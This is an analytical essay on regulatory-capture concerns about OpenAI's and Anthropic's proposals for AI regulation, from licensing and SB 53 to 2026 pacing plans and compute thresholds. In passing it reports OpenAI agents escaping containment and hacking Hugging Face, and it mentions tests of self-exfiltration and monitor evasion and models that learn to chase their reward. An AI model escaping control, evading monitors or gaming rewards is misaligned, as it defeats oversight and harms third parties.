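# Regulatory capture concerns when AI developers ask governments to regulate them

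## What regulatory capture is and what AI developers have asked for

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry or some of its firms. Economists and political scientists developed the idea by studying railways, trucking, electricity and other older industries. Since 2023, critics have also used it against frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Two of these companies, OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude), have repeatedly asked governments to regulate the technology they sell. In 2026 they asked for mandatory tests and limits on how fast AI may advance.

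A company that asks for rules on its own product invites suspicion. Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, asked whether OpenAI's calls for audits were genuine or served to build a "regulatory moat" that only well-resourced, established firms could cross. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives another reason for wanting rules. In an essay quoted at length in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), he argues that one careless developer is enough to put the public at risk, so the rules have to bind everyone. Nemitz's suspicion and Amodei's reason could both be right about the same request, so judging it requires a definition of capture strict enough to rule out some accusations.

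### Where the idea comes from

The older view, which economists call the public interest theory of regulation, is that governments regulate to correct market failures. A market fails when it leaves people worse off than they need to be. The textbook case is a factory that pays nothing for the river it pollutes and therefore pollutes too much. The same reasoning applies fairly easily to AI. A developer collects the revenue from a new model, while strangers bear much of the damage if someone uses that model to attack a hospital's computers. A rule that forces the developer to test the model first would put more of the burden of preventing that damage on the company that earns the revenue. A known gap in the theory is that it describes what regulation is for but explains little about why a legislature would pass the good rule, or how anyone could check afterwards that the rule had served the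 public.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, attacked this view in his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation". He argued that industries seek regulation because the state's power to forbid, compel, tax and subsidise can be very valuable to them. One of the most valuable forms of regulation is control over entry, meaning rules that keep new competitors out or slow their growth.

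Stigler's explanation of why customers usually lose to industry, even though they pay for the rules that favour it, rests on the economist Mancur Olson's work on collective action. As ProMarket (2021) recounts, a compact group of producers organises more easily than a scattered public. Suppose a rule costs 100 million customers one dollar each and gives the proceeds to five firms. Each firm gains 20 million dollars, which makes lobbying for the rule worthwhile. Each customer loses only a dollar, which is too little to justify the effort of finding out about the rule. Stigler concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "designed and operated primarily for" the industry's benefit, though he allowed that an industry sometimes has regulation thrust upon it. His article is now closely associated with the phrase "regulatory capture", but *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by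 Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that he never used the phrase in it.

Capture can also happen when nobody in the industry wanted the regulator in the first place. A legislature sets up an agency to protect the public, often after a disaster, and for some years the agency does so. Then public attention moves elsewhere, while the industry stays involved. The agency needs experts, and most of them work, used to work or hope to work for the companies it inspects. Officials can start to see problems as the companies do even if nobody pays them to. The US Department of Transportation found that managers at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the country's air safety regulator, had let Southwest Airlines fly 46 aircraft in 2006 and 2007 that were overdue for safety inspections. An inspector who tried to ground planes said that supervisors friendly with the airline had stopped him. The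 case is relevant to AI because Amodei has proposed the FAA as the model for regulating it.

One can look for Stigler's kind of capture in who asked for a law and who drafted it, but this slower co-option would appear in what an agency does years after its founding. Most accusations against AI developers are of Stigler's kind, because the United States has no AI regulator with much power to subvert. But even a request made in good faith could create an agency that the industry co-opts ten years later.

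Economists often discuss capture together with rent-seeking, which means pursuing income through political favours, such as protection from competitors, rather than by making something people want to buy.

### A test for capture

Accusations of capture are cheap. The New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* reports that most people who make them never try to establish a well-specified causal claim. The stricter standard that many scholars now use comes from Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and David Moss of Harvard Business School, the editors of a 2014 volume on the subject. For Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, regulation is captured when it is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". The definition covers both the text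 of a law and the way officials apply it. Anyone who alleges capture then has three things to do:

1. State what the public interest requires in the case at hand.
2. Show that policy moved away from that and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry acted to bring the shift about, and meant to.

The first step, identifying the public interest, is hard because people disagree about what it is. Carpenter, in an article for ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. Capture then means that special interests have moved policy away from a statute's purpose. This approach works well for drug safety or offshore drilling. It offers little guidance for frontier AI because Congress has passed no general statute on it, so critics and companies have to argue from their own ideas of what the public needs.

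The remaining steps rule out much of what people loosely call capture. A single bad decision is not enough, because the shift has to be consistent or repeated. A mistake that happens to please the industry is not capture either. Ordinary influence also falls short of capture, though the academic panel described in The Regulatory Review's *When the Rule-Makers Are Captured* (2016) debated where the line falls. Carpenter treats capture as a matter of degree, from weak to strong. In the volume's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter write that the evidence no longer supports the older view that powerful incumbents inevitably buy their regulators and always gut the public interest.

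A company's support for a rule does not by itself pass this test. Support is an action by the industry, which is part of what the last step requires, but it doesn't show whether the rule departs from the public interest. An airline may favour strict inspections because crashes frighten passengers away from every airline, and the inspections still save lives. Showing that the company gains is not enough either, since a rule can benefit both its sponsor and the public. The accuser has to identify a clause, exemption or threshold that a legislator who cared only about the public would not have chosen, and provide evidence that the company worked to put it there.

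A company that opposes regulation can also be engaged in capture, because a firm can capture a regulator by blocking a strict bill as well as by writing a weak one. Most of what AI developers have asked for has not yet become regulation, so accusing them of capture over a proposal means predicting what law might result from it. It therefore makes sense to start with the content of each proposal.

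### Licences, then transparency

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that Congress should create a new agency to license AI development above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to revoke the licence of a developer that broke the agency's safety standards. Altman also asked for tests of dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of its developer's control, and for audits by independent experts. A licence is about the strongest tool a regulator has, because it makes an activity illegal until the state permits it.

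Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) extended the idea internationally. It called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, to oversee "superintelligence", the company's word for AI systems far more capable than any that then existed. Developers above some threshold of capability or computing power would have to admit inspectors, undergo audits, pass safety tests and accept limits on how they deploy their systems. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would face none of these requirements, and OpenAI named licences and audits as burdens they should be spared. The company also suggested an agreement to cap the yearly growth of AI capability at the frontier. Such limits on the pace of development became the main demand of 2026.

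In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required safety protocols before deployment, third-party audits, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI’s New ‘Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age’ is a Policymercial*, notes that the bill resembled what Altman had asked Congress for, but OpenAI opposed it and lobbied Governor Gavin Newsom to veto it, which he did. Salvaggio allows that OpenAI may have disliked the details or thought a state was the wrong body to regulate AI. Even so, the episode suggests giving more weight to a company's position on an actual bill than to its position on regulation in general. Anthropic did not fully support the bill either. Amodei wrote two public letters about it and later described his feelings about it as mixed.

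Later requests were milder. In 2025 Anthropic backed transparency laws, the best known being California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York's RAISE Act, and in early 2026 it backed a similar bill in Illinois, SB 315. Under SB 53, the largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks, disclose their test results when they release a model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The act also protects employees who raise concerns, but it gives no official the power to stop a model from being trained or sold.

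In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains asking for so little by saying that nobody yet knew enough to ask for more. He writes that the dangers of 2023 and 2024 were foreseeable in outline but not in detail, and that a law written then would probably have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He cites Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy, where requirements that turn out to matter very little can take 95% of the compliance effort. The argument is reasonable, and regulators in other fields have met the same problem. But a company that simply preferred the least burdensome rule would be expected to make the same argument, and we can't tell from his account whether the motive was that preference or a lack of knowledge.

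### Mandatory testing

By mid-2026 both companies had moved on from transparency. On 2 June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, "Democratic Governance of Frontier AI". Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a markup for the Institute for Security and Technology, goes through it clause by clause. Developers would have to:

- evaluate their models for severe risks, among them cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and progress towards recursive self-improvement (the use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems);
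- publish safety frameworks and reports, with redactions for security and trade secrets;
- hire an independent auditor every year;
- report critical safety incidents, protect whistleblowers, and guard the trained parameters of unreleased models against theft.

The main proposal was a compulsory evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, would evaluate the most capable models once it had the staff and equipment. It could recommend changes but could not block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. In return, Congress would override state laws that deal with the same risks, which is known as federal preemption.

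Khan judges that "mandatory" here is closer to "advisory", and that the scheme would bind companies least when CAISI was most overloaded. She credits OpenAI's design with avoiding a single government censor between a company and the public, which is a legitimate aim in a liberal state. OpenAI also wanted companies to stay liable for severe harms, with no blanket exemption for those that follow the rules. But liability is imposed after the harm has happened, which is late if the harm is a catastrophe. Khan adds that there are no agreed methods for measuring recursive self-improvement or loss of control, so several of the duties would have little content until such methods exist.

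Anthropic's proposal came eight days after OpenAI's and differed on the decisive point. Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which an airline cannot fly until a regulator has certified them. A qualified third party would have to test each covered model for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Amodei limited the blocking power to these four risks and asked for safeguards against political favouritism.

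According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the accompanying framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations and that also either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The 10^25 figure is a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model falls under a rule. Anthropic wanted the government to review these criteria at least once a year and eventually replace the compute threshold with a measure of capability, because dangerous models will probably take less and less computation to train.

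Covered developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days. They would also engage at least one independent evaluator within six months of the law taking effect. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's own summary of the framework, presents the regular risk reports and outside evaluators as the additions to what California and New York already require. It asks for "surgical" preemption, in which federal law would displace state law on the safety functions it covers and states would keep authority over matters such as child safety and consumer protection.

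Within two weeks, the two companies had asked for mandatory testing that would give the government very different powers. Anthropic's plan would let an official stop a company from selling a product, while OpenAI's would let the official embarrass the company. A critic who accuses both of wanting regulation for the same purpose has to explain why their proposals differ so much.

### Limits on the pace of development

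In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI escaped containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which made it easier to argue for controls on models still inside the laboratory. Ekonomist's Turkish report *Yapay zekada "Hız sınırı" tartışması* describes Amodei's later call for a slowdown as following this and similar incidents. Late that month, 1,224 employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and legal tools for pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. They wanted the ability to slow down later and left open whether anyone should slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

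In September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", with a three-step plan that ran from placing outside evaluators inside companies to coordinating with China. Altman responded within days. He welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, but according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he saw no need for companies to wait for legislation before acting. He also wrote that OpenAI now prepares an explicit safety argument before large training runs that it expects to raise a model's capabilities, whereas older company policies focused mainly on finished models.

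Amodei turned his plan into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out five principles, which would bind companies at or near the frontier as follows:

1. A developer would complete a risk assessment when it starts training a new frontier model and when it begins to use one internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
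2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models. The government could block a release, and also training or internal use, through a defined administrative process.
3. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.
4. After training a model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. A regulator could extend the wait. The purpose is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves with no human involved.
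5. If a model reached a given level of capability without meeting the safety and security standard for that level, the authorities could stop its training or deployment.

The wording of the final principle follows Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report that describes it more exactly than most English coverage. Only this principle would regulate speed directly, since a company whose safety work fell behind would have to stop until that work caught up.

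Amodei's November essay extends the government power he proposed in June from the sale of a model back to its training. It also shifts his position on state law. It treats a federal law as primarily a floor, leaving states free to go further in most areas, and rejects the idea that compliance should shield a company from lawsuits. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports both positions but doubts that the assessments and tests would constrain companies, because it is hard to specify a risk report that a reluctant company could not game. This is a real weakness in the outline, because its principles oblige nobody until someone drafts them into specific clauses, and an industry can do the most to help itself during that drafting.

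Other critics think that the proposal falls short by design. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei rejects a ban or a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build such systems first. This disagreement concerns the first step of Carpenter and Moss's test, and people on either side can call Amodei's outline capture while meaning nearly opposite things. If the public interest requires a ban, a law that lets development continue at a measured pace is too lenient on the industry. The same law is too strict if the public interest requires rapid progress with few restraints, and critics would then probably accuse established companies of wanting to hold back everyone behind them.

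Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own memo on the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes evolving limits on how intelligent AI systems may become relative to people, and requiring developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The main criterion for the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning how well people can still observe what a model is doing. OpenAI favours setting the thresholds using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations.

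It is debatable whether this counts as a request for regulation. The memo calls for common standards among developers and leaves the largest question, how far AI should exceed human intelligence, to "society". InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report, observes that the memo doesn't settle how anyone would enforce the limits or what governments would do. It also reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a post in which Altman called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. As written, the memo would not oblige any company to do anything. Altman's 2023 licensing proposal was also vague, but it included an agency that could refuse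 licences.

### Which requests became law

Only the transparency requests have become law, and only in the states. California's SB 53 passed in 2025 and is in force, with penalties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, examines the choices California now faces in implementing it. New York's RAISE Act is also law. The status of Illinois's SB 315 is less clear. Amodei lists it among the laws Anthropic helped to pass, while Khan, writing in June 2026, described the group of state measures that includes it as "recent and pending".

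None of the stronger requests has got that far. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman asked for, and no international inspectorate for AI exists. The White House's June 2026 executive order deals with voluntary checks before release, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology executives signed in September, is also voluntary. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan discussion draft that includes incident reporting, but at the end of November Stanton still described American AI legislation as largely stalled.

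For now, the state transparency laws are the only rules on this list to which Carpenter and Moss's test can be applied in full. That may change after Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Their Senate leadership has promised to make AI a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects Democrats to try to regulate AI and the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass.

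## How a safety rule can protect established companies

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, provided the rule costs its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Stigler's theory explains why an industry would want the state to keep newcomers out, while raising rivals' costs explains why an incumbent, a firm already established in the market, might welcome a burden that it also bears. Salop and Scheffman (1983) built the first formal model of this in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, a paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law.

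### How the mechanism works

Salop and Scheffman begin by comparing raising rivals' costs with predatory pricing, in which a large firm sells at a loss until smaller ones give up. The predator sells more than its victims, so it loses money faster than they do, and it can only hope to earn the money back later. Raising rivals' costs can be profitable at once, even if no rival goes bankrupt. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may shut rivals out while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

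Their model has one large firm that sets the price and a fringe of small firms that follow it. Applied to a new rule, it runs like this:

1. The rule adds to every firm's costs, and adds more per unit of output for the small firms than for the large one.
2. The small firms produce less. Some close, and others that had planned to enter the market never do.
3. With less on sale, the price rises.
4. The large firm sells at the new price. It gains if the price has risen by more than the rule added to its own average cost.

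If the large firm keeps its output steady, the model gives the size of the price rise as

c ÷ (1 + d ÷ (s × (1 − m)))

where c is the increase in what one more unit costs a small firm, and m is the large firm's market share. The letter d stands for how strongly buyers react to prices (the percentage by which they cut their purchases when the price goes up by 1%), and s for how strongly small firms react (the percentage by which they expand output).

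If a large firm has 60% of the market, d is 1 and s is 2, a rule that adds $9 to small firms' cost per unit raises the price by $4. If the rule adds only $1 to the large firm's average cost, that firm earns $3 more on every unit. If the large firm instead has 90% of the market and nothing else changes, the price rises by only $1.50, because the small firms supplied so little that reducing their output barely affects it. A near-monopolist therefore has less to gain from burdening its existing rivals than a firm with substantial competition does.

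Customers usually lose, since higher costs tend to mean higher prices. But Salop and Scheffman allow that buyers may be better off even at the higher price if the change also makes the product more attractive. This exception matters a lot for safety rules, because a hospital, for example, might pay more for a model that an outside laboratory has tested. So the mechanism gives companies a motive for capture, but it doesn't prove that capture has happened.

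### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose, for illustration, that complying with an AI safety law costs every company $10 million a year for testers, lawyers and auditors, whatever its size. That is 0.02% of revenue for a developer with $50 billion in revenue, but 50% for one with $20 million, which would probably close or never start.

Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, point out that the traditional theory deals with variable costs, which grow with every unit sold. An annual audit is a fixed cost. A small developer that pays for one has no new reason to raise its prices, because serving one more customer costs the same as before. So a fixed cost mostly protects an incumbent by driving competitors out or keeping them from entering.

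If the $20 million firm closes, the market loses about 0.04% of its supply. Suppose that no other firm expands and that buyers cut their purchases by 1% for each 1% rise in price. The price then rises by about 0.04%, which brings the large developer $20 million. After paying its own $10 million, it is $10 million better off, which is barely worth a lobbying campaign for a company with $50 billion in revenue. The payoff becomes large only if the rule removes hundreds of such firms, or the one that would have grown into a serious competitor. This makes the accusation hard to test, because nobody can count the companies that would have existed without the rule.

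### Meat, airlines, tobacco and data protection

Critics of AI regulation often cite the meatpackers. Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a commentary that relies on the economist Patrick Newman, recounts that the large Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because European countries were restricting American meat on sanitary grounds and inspection reopened those markets. When Congress extended the system in 1906, the main dispute was over who would pay for the inspectors. Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay, the packers wanted the Treasury to keep paying, and the packers won. Newman argues that they kept inspection at public expense and pushed compliance requirements onto their smaller competitors.

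The packers got something they wanted, but the case fits the theory less well than it first appears. Free inspection is worth more, relative to sales, to a small plant than to a large one, so the packers' victory over fees cost taxpayers money without raising their rivals' costs. The expense of meeting the sanitary standards could hurt small plants, but the 1906 act left out those that sold only within their own state, and Congress did not close that gap until 1967. Gary Libecap's "The Rise of the Chicago Packers and the Origins of Meat Inspection and Antitrust" (1992) also emphasizes the need to reassure buyers at a time when local slaughterhouses were spreading fears of diseased Chicago beef.

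The evidence on airlines is much stronger. From 1938 to 1978, an airline needed a certificate from the Civil Aeronautics Board to fly between American states. Between 1950 and 1974, the board received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the industry and granted none, according to Stephen Breyer's *Regulation and Its Reform* (1982). The board did not control flights within a single state, so economists could compare fares with and without its regulation. Michael Levine found in 1965 that fares between Los Angeles and San Francisco were around half those on interstate routes of similar length. Economists still disagree about how much of the extra revenue the airlines kept as profit, because the airlines spent a good part of it competing with each other through frequent, half-empty flights.

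But the board decided whether the public needed another airline, not whether the airline was safe, so incumbents could argue that no new airline was needed. Congress abolished that control and kept the safety rules, and new airlines still entered the market. For AI, this suggests examining the grounds on which an agency may refuse a licence. An agency that can refuse one only because a model failed a safety test has far less power to protect incumbents than one that can also consider whether the market needs another developer.

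The closest parallel to a leading company asking for regulation without its rivals comes from tobacco. Philip Morris, which makes Marlboro, campaigned for years for the law that put cigarettes under the Food and Drug Administration in 2009. Its main competitors, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the law, and critics nicknamed it the Marlboro Monopoly Act. The law limited advertising, which does the least harm to the best-known brand. It also required new products to get the agency's authorisation or show that they were substantially equivalent to products already on sale in February 2007.

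Many public health groups wanted the law too, and Philip Morris's motives were broader than the nickname implies. Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's internal documents for "Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco" (2005) and found that it was trying to repair its public image, gain legitimacy and improve its position in court. They had access to these documents because lawsuits had forced tobacco companies to release millions of pages. Outsiders have no comparable documents from AI developers, so most claims about the developers' motives, friendly or hostile, rest on public statements.

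The best measurements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg tracked the outside technology suppliers that more than 27,000 websites used before and after the law took effect in May 2018. Within a week, websites had cut their use of such suppliers by 15% for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Both effects had faded overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted among advertising suppliers. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janssen and colleagues, found that about a third of the apps on Google's store disappeared after the law took effect, and launches of new ones fell by half.

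Whether the GDPR entrenched the largest companies therefore depends on the market and on how long one waits before measuring. Large American technology companies had also lobbied to weaken the law. A rule can help incumbents that never wanted it, and such a case would fail the last step of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires intent.

### Sacks's objection and the companies' reply

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, makes the fixed-cost argument against Amodei's November plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him calling the plan's requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially when a lab sells a single family of models. He says the plan cannot work for the many small custom models that businesses are now building.

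The point about model families is sound if a law requires an assessment for each model. A laboratory with one flagship can spread the cost over millions of customers, while a firm that builds 50 specialised models for 50 clients pays for 50 assessments. This disadvantage matters much less if the law doesn't cover the specialised models, and Amodei's principles are meant for companies at or near the frontier. His outline is not yet a bill, so Sacks is in effect predicting that legislators will define the law's scope badly.

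There is also some tension in Sacks's case. In a September post, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he described Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly whose lead was, by their own account, widening. If he is right, small firms take little business from them today, and burdening those firms would gain the leaders little. His charge must then be about future challengers. That is a reasonable worry in an industry where a new laboratory can reach the frontier in a few years, but it differs from the claim that the leaders want to crush today's startups.

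Companies reply that the rules exempt small firms. In 2025, Trump's AI advisor, David Sacks, accused Anthropic of regulatory capture after it backed California's SB 53. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark answered that simple rules with thresholds to protect startups could benefit the whole industry.

SB 53 sets one threshold for computing power and another for revenue. A "frontier model" is one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or started training such a model and that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety framework. Frontier developers with less revenue must still publish a basic report with each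 frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents.

The numbers mostly support this reply. In the example of the $10 million compliance bill, the smallest firm covered pays half its revenue if there is no revenue threshold, but only 2% if the threshold is $500 million. That share is still a hundred times what the developer with $50 billion in revenue pays, but a 2% cost rarely decides whether a company survives. The compute threshold also excludes small firms. 10^26 operations cost about $140 million, assuming rented Nvidia H100 chips at two dollars an hour and 40% utilisation, and a company that can afford that can generally afford an auditor.

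The 2026 proposals would burden developers more than SB 53 does, partly by delaying them. The effect of Amodei's proposed 60-to-90-day wait on competition depends on which new models count as significantly more capable. If the standard is the best model from any developer, only the leader has to wait, and its followers catch up. If the standard is the same developer's previous model, every developer has to wait, and the leader keeps its lead. In a future bill, that definition would be a better place to look first for capture than the fees.

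### What a compute threshold misses

The exemption for small firms works only if the threshold still covers the models the law is meant to regulate. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said these included models that had advanced the frontier. Commenters on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum discussion, noted that the figure includes the later stages of training, as SB 53's count does. One of them, Vladimir Nesov, added that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold.

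SB 53 still covers Anthropic, because one sufficiently large model makes a company a frontier developer. But the duties to publish a report at release and to notify the state of incidents apply only to frontier models, so a covered company can sell a very capable model that is exempt from them.

The gap may already have mattered. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July, California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. McCandlish blames reliance on the 10^26 figure, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. That may be only part of the explanation, since SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly, mostly by death, injury or catastrophic harm. Lowering the compute threshold would not by itself make every such hack reportable.

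A computation threshold that is too high burdens no startups, but it lets a company support the law in public while many of its own products fall below the threshold. Anthropic also knew how much computation its models took, while legislators did not, because the leading laboratories keep such figures secret. An accuser could build a better case for regulatory capture on these facts than on fixed costs.

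Anthropic's later conduct counts against that case. McCandlish says the company described 10^26 as a starting point when it backed SB 53, and since June it has proposed 10^25 instead. He thinks the lower figure may affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because he believes its training is more efficient. Outsiders can't check that comparison without the other companies' data. But Anthropic's proposal to lower the figure is public, and a company that wanted to keep its models out of the law would not have made it or published the numbers that show why the change is needed.

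A lower threshold could burden small companies. On the same assumptions as before, 10^25 operations cost about $14 million, which many startups can afford. Anthropic's framework protects them with separate tests of AI revenue and research spending, but those tests would also completely exempt a small, efficient laboratory with a dangerous model. As training becomes cheaper, it becomes harder for a single compute threshold to spare small companies and still catch dangerous models.

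Ziosi lists the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the state's Department of Technology to recommend annual updates, starting in 2027, to the definitions that determine which companies are covered, though the legislature would still have to adopt them.

### Other ways to decide who is covered

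Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed comparing models by pretraining loss, the measure behind the perplexity limits in OpenAI's November memo. Developers measure it after the first stage of training, and lower is better. Unlike a count of operations, it reflects efficiency gains. A METR employee quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* considers it much better than compute alone for that reason.

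In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. He compares loss with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. As IT之家 reports, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, about 0.904, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o1 scored 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, and scored 137, while o3, at 0.902, scored 149. A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also expects developers to game any single measure. He warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push them towards heavier reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to chase its score.

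He prefers a combination: capability tests after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, measurements of how much AI is speeding up research, outside auditors inside the companies, and a delay before a new model helps to build its successor. This would track the danger more closely than a count of operations, but it would also bring back some of the fixed cost that thresholds were supposed to remove, since a startup might have to pay for tests to prove that the law doesn't apply to it. A developer can estimate its computation before training begins, at almost no expense. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), therefore recommend compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. This still seems sensible, provided that the filter is set well below the frontier and regularly updated.

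Governments can also lower costs for small firms directly. In November 2026, a panel appointed by Governor Newsom recommended funding CalCompute, a planned public computing service, through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). The largest developers would probably pay most of the surcharge, and it would fund computing power, a much higher barrier for new developers than compliance. It is unclear how much the surcharge could raise, but the amount would be small compared with the price of a frontier training run.

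Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that laws for a few frontier companies may be necessary now, but call them incomplete because AI developers depend on cloud, search and app-store markets that Congress never regulated. Beyond relief from costs, they want a new agency that would enforce safety testing and promote competition. An agency with both duties would at least have to consider how a safety rule affects new entrants.

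### Open-weight models

Exempting small companies does not settle the dispute over open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. In 2025, after Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with little human oversight, Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare people into rules meant to shut out open-source competitors, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta was then one of the best-known publishers of open models.

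The economics support his suspicion better than the one about startups. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, any company with enough chips can sell access to it, so the price falls towards the cost of running it. In Salop and Scheffman's terms, the small suppliers can expand very easily. If s rises from 2 to 20 in the earlier example, with the large firm back at 60% of the market, a $9 increase in the small firms' costs raises the price by $8 instead of $4. A rule that handicapped open-weight models could therefore be worth a great deal to a company that sells access to a closed one. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive challenge to Anthropic and OpenAI, though it concedes that Amodei's September essay did not mention them.

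A law can put developers of open-weight models at a disadvantage without mentioning them. Suppose it requires every developer to test a model, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous. The developer of a closed model can do all of this on its own servers, where it can see suspicious requests, ban users, fix faults overnight or switch the model off. The developer of an open-weight model can test it before publication, but the result covers only that version, and users can remove the safeguards with a little more training. After publication, the developer cannot see how people use their copies or take them back. The California panel also wants developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down in an emergency. If that requirement applied to every copy, it would in effect ban publishing the weights of any model large enough for the law to cover.

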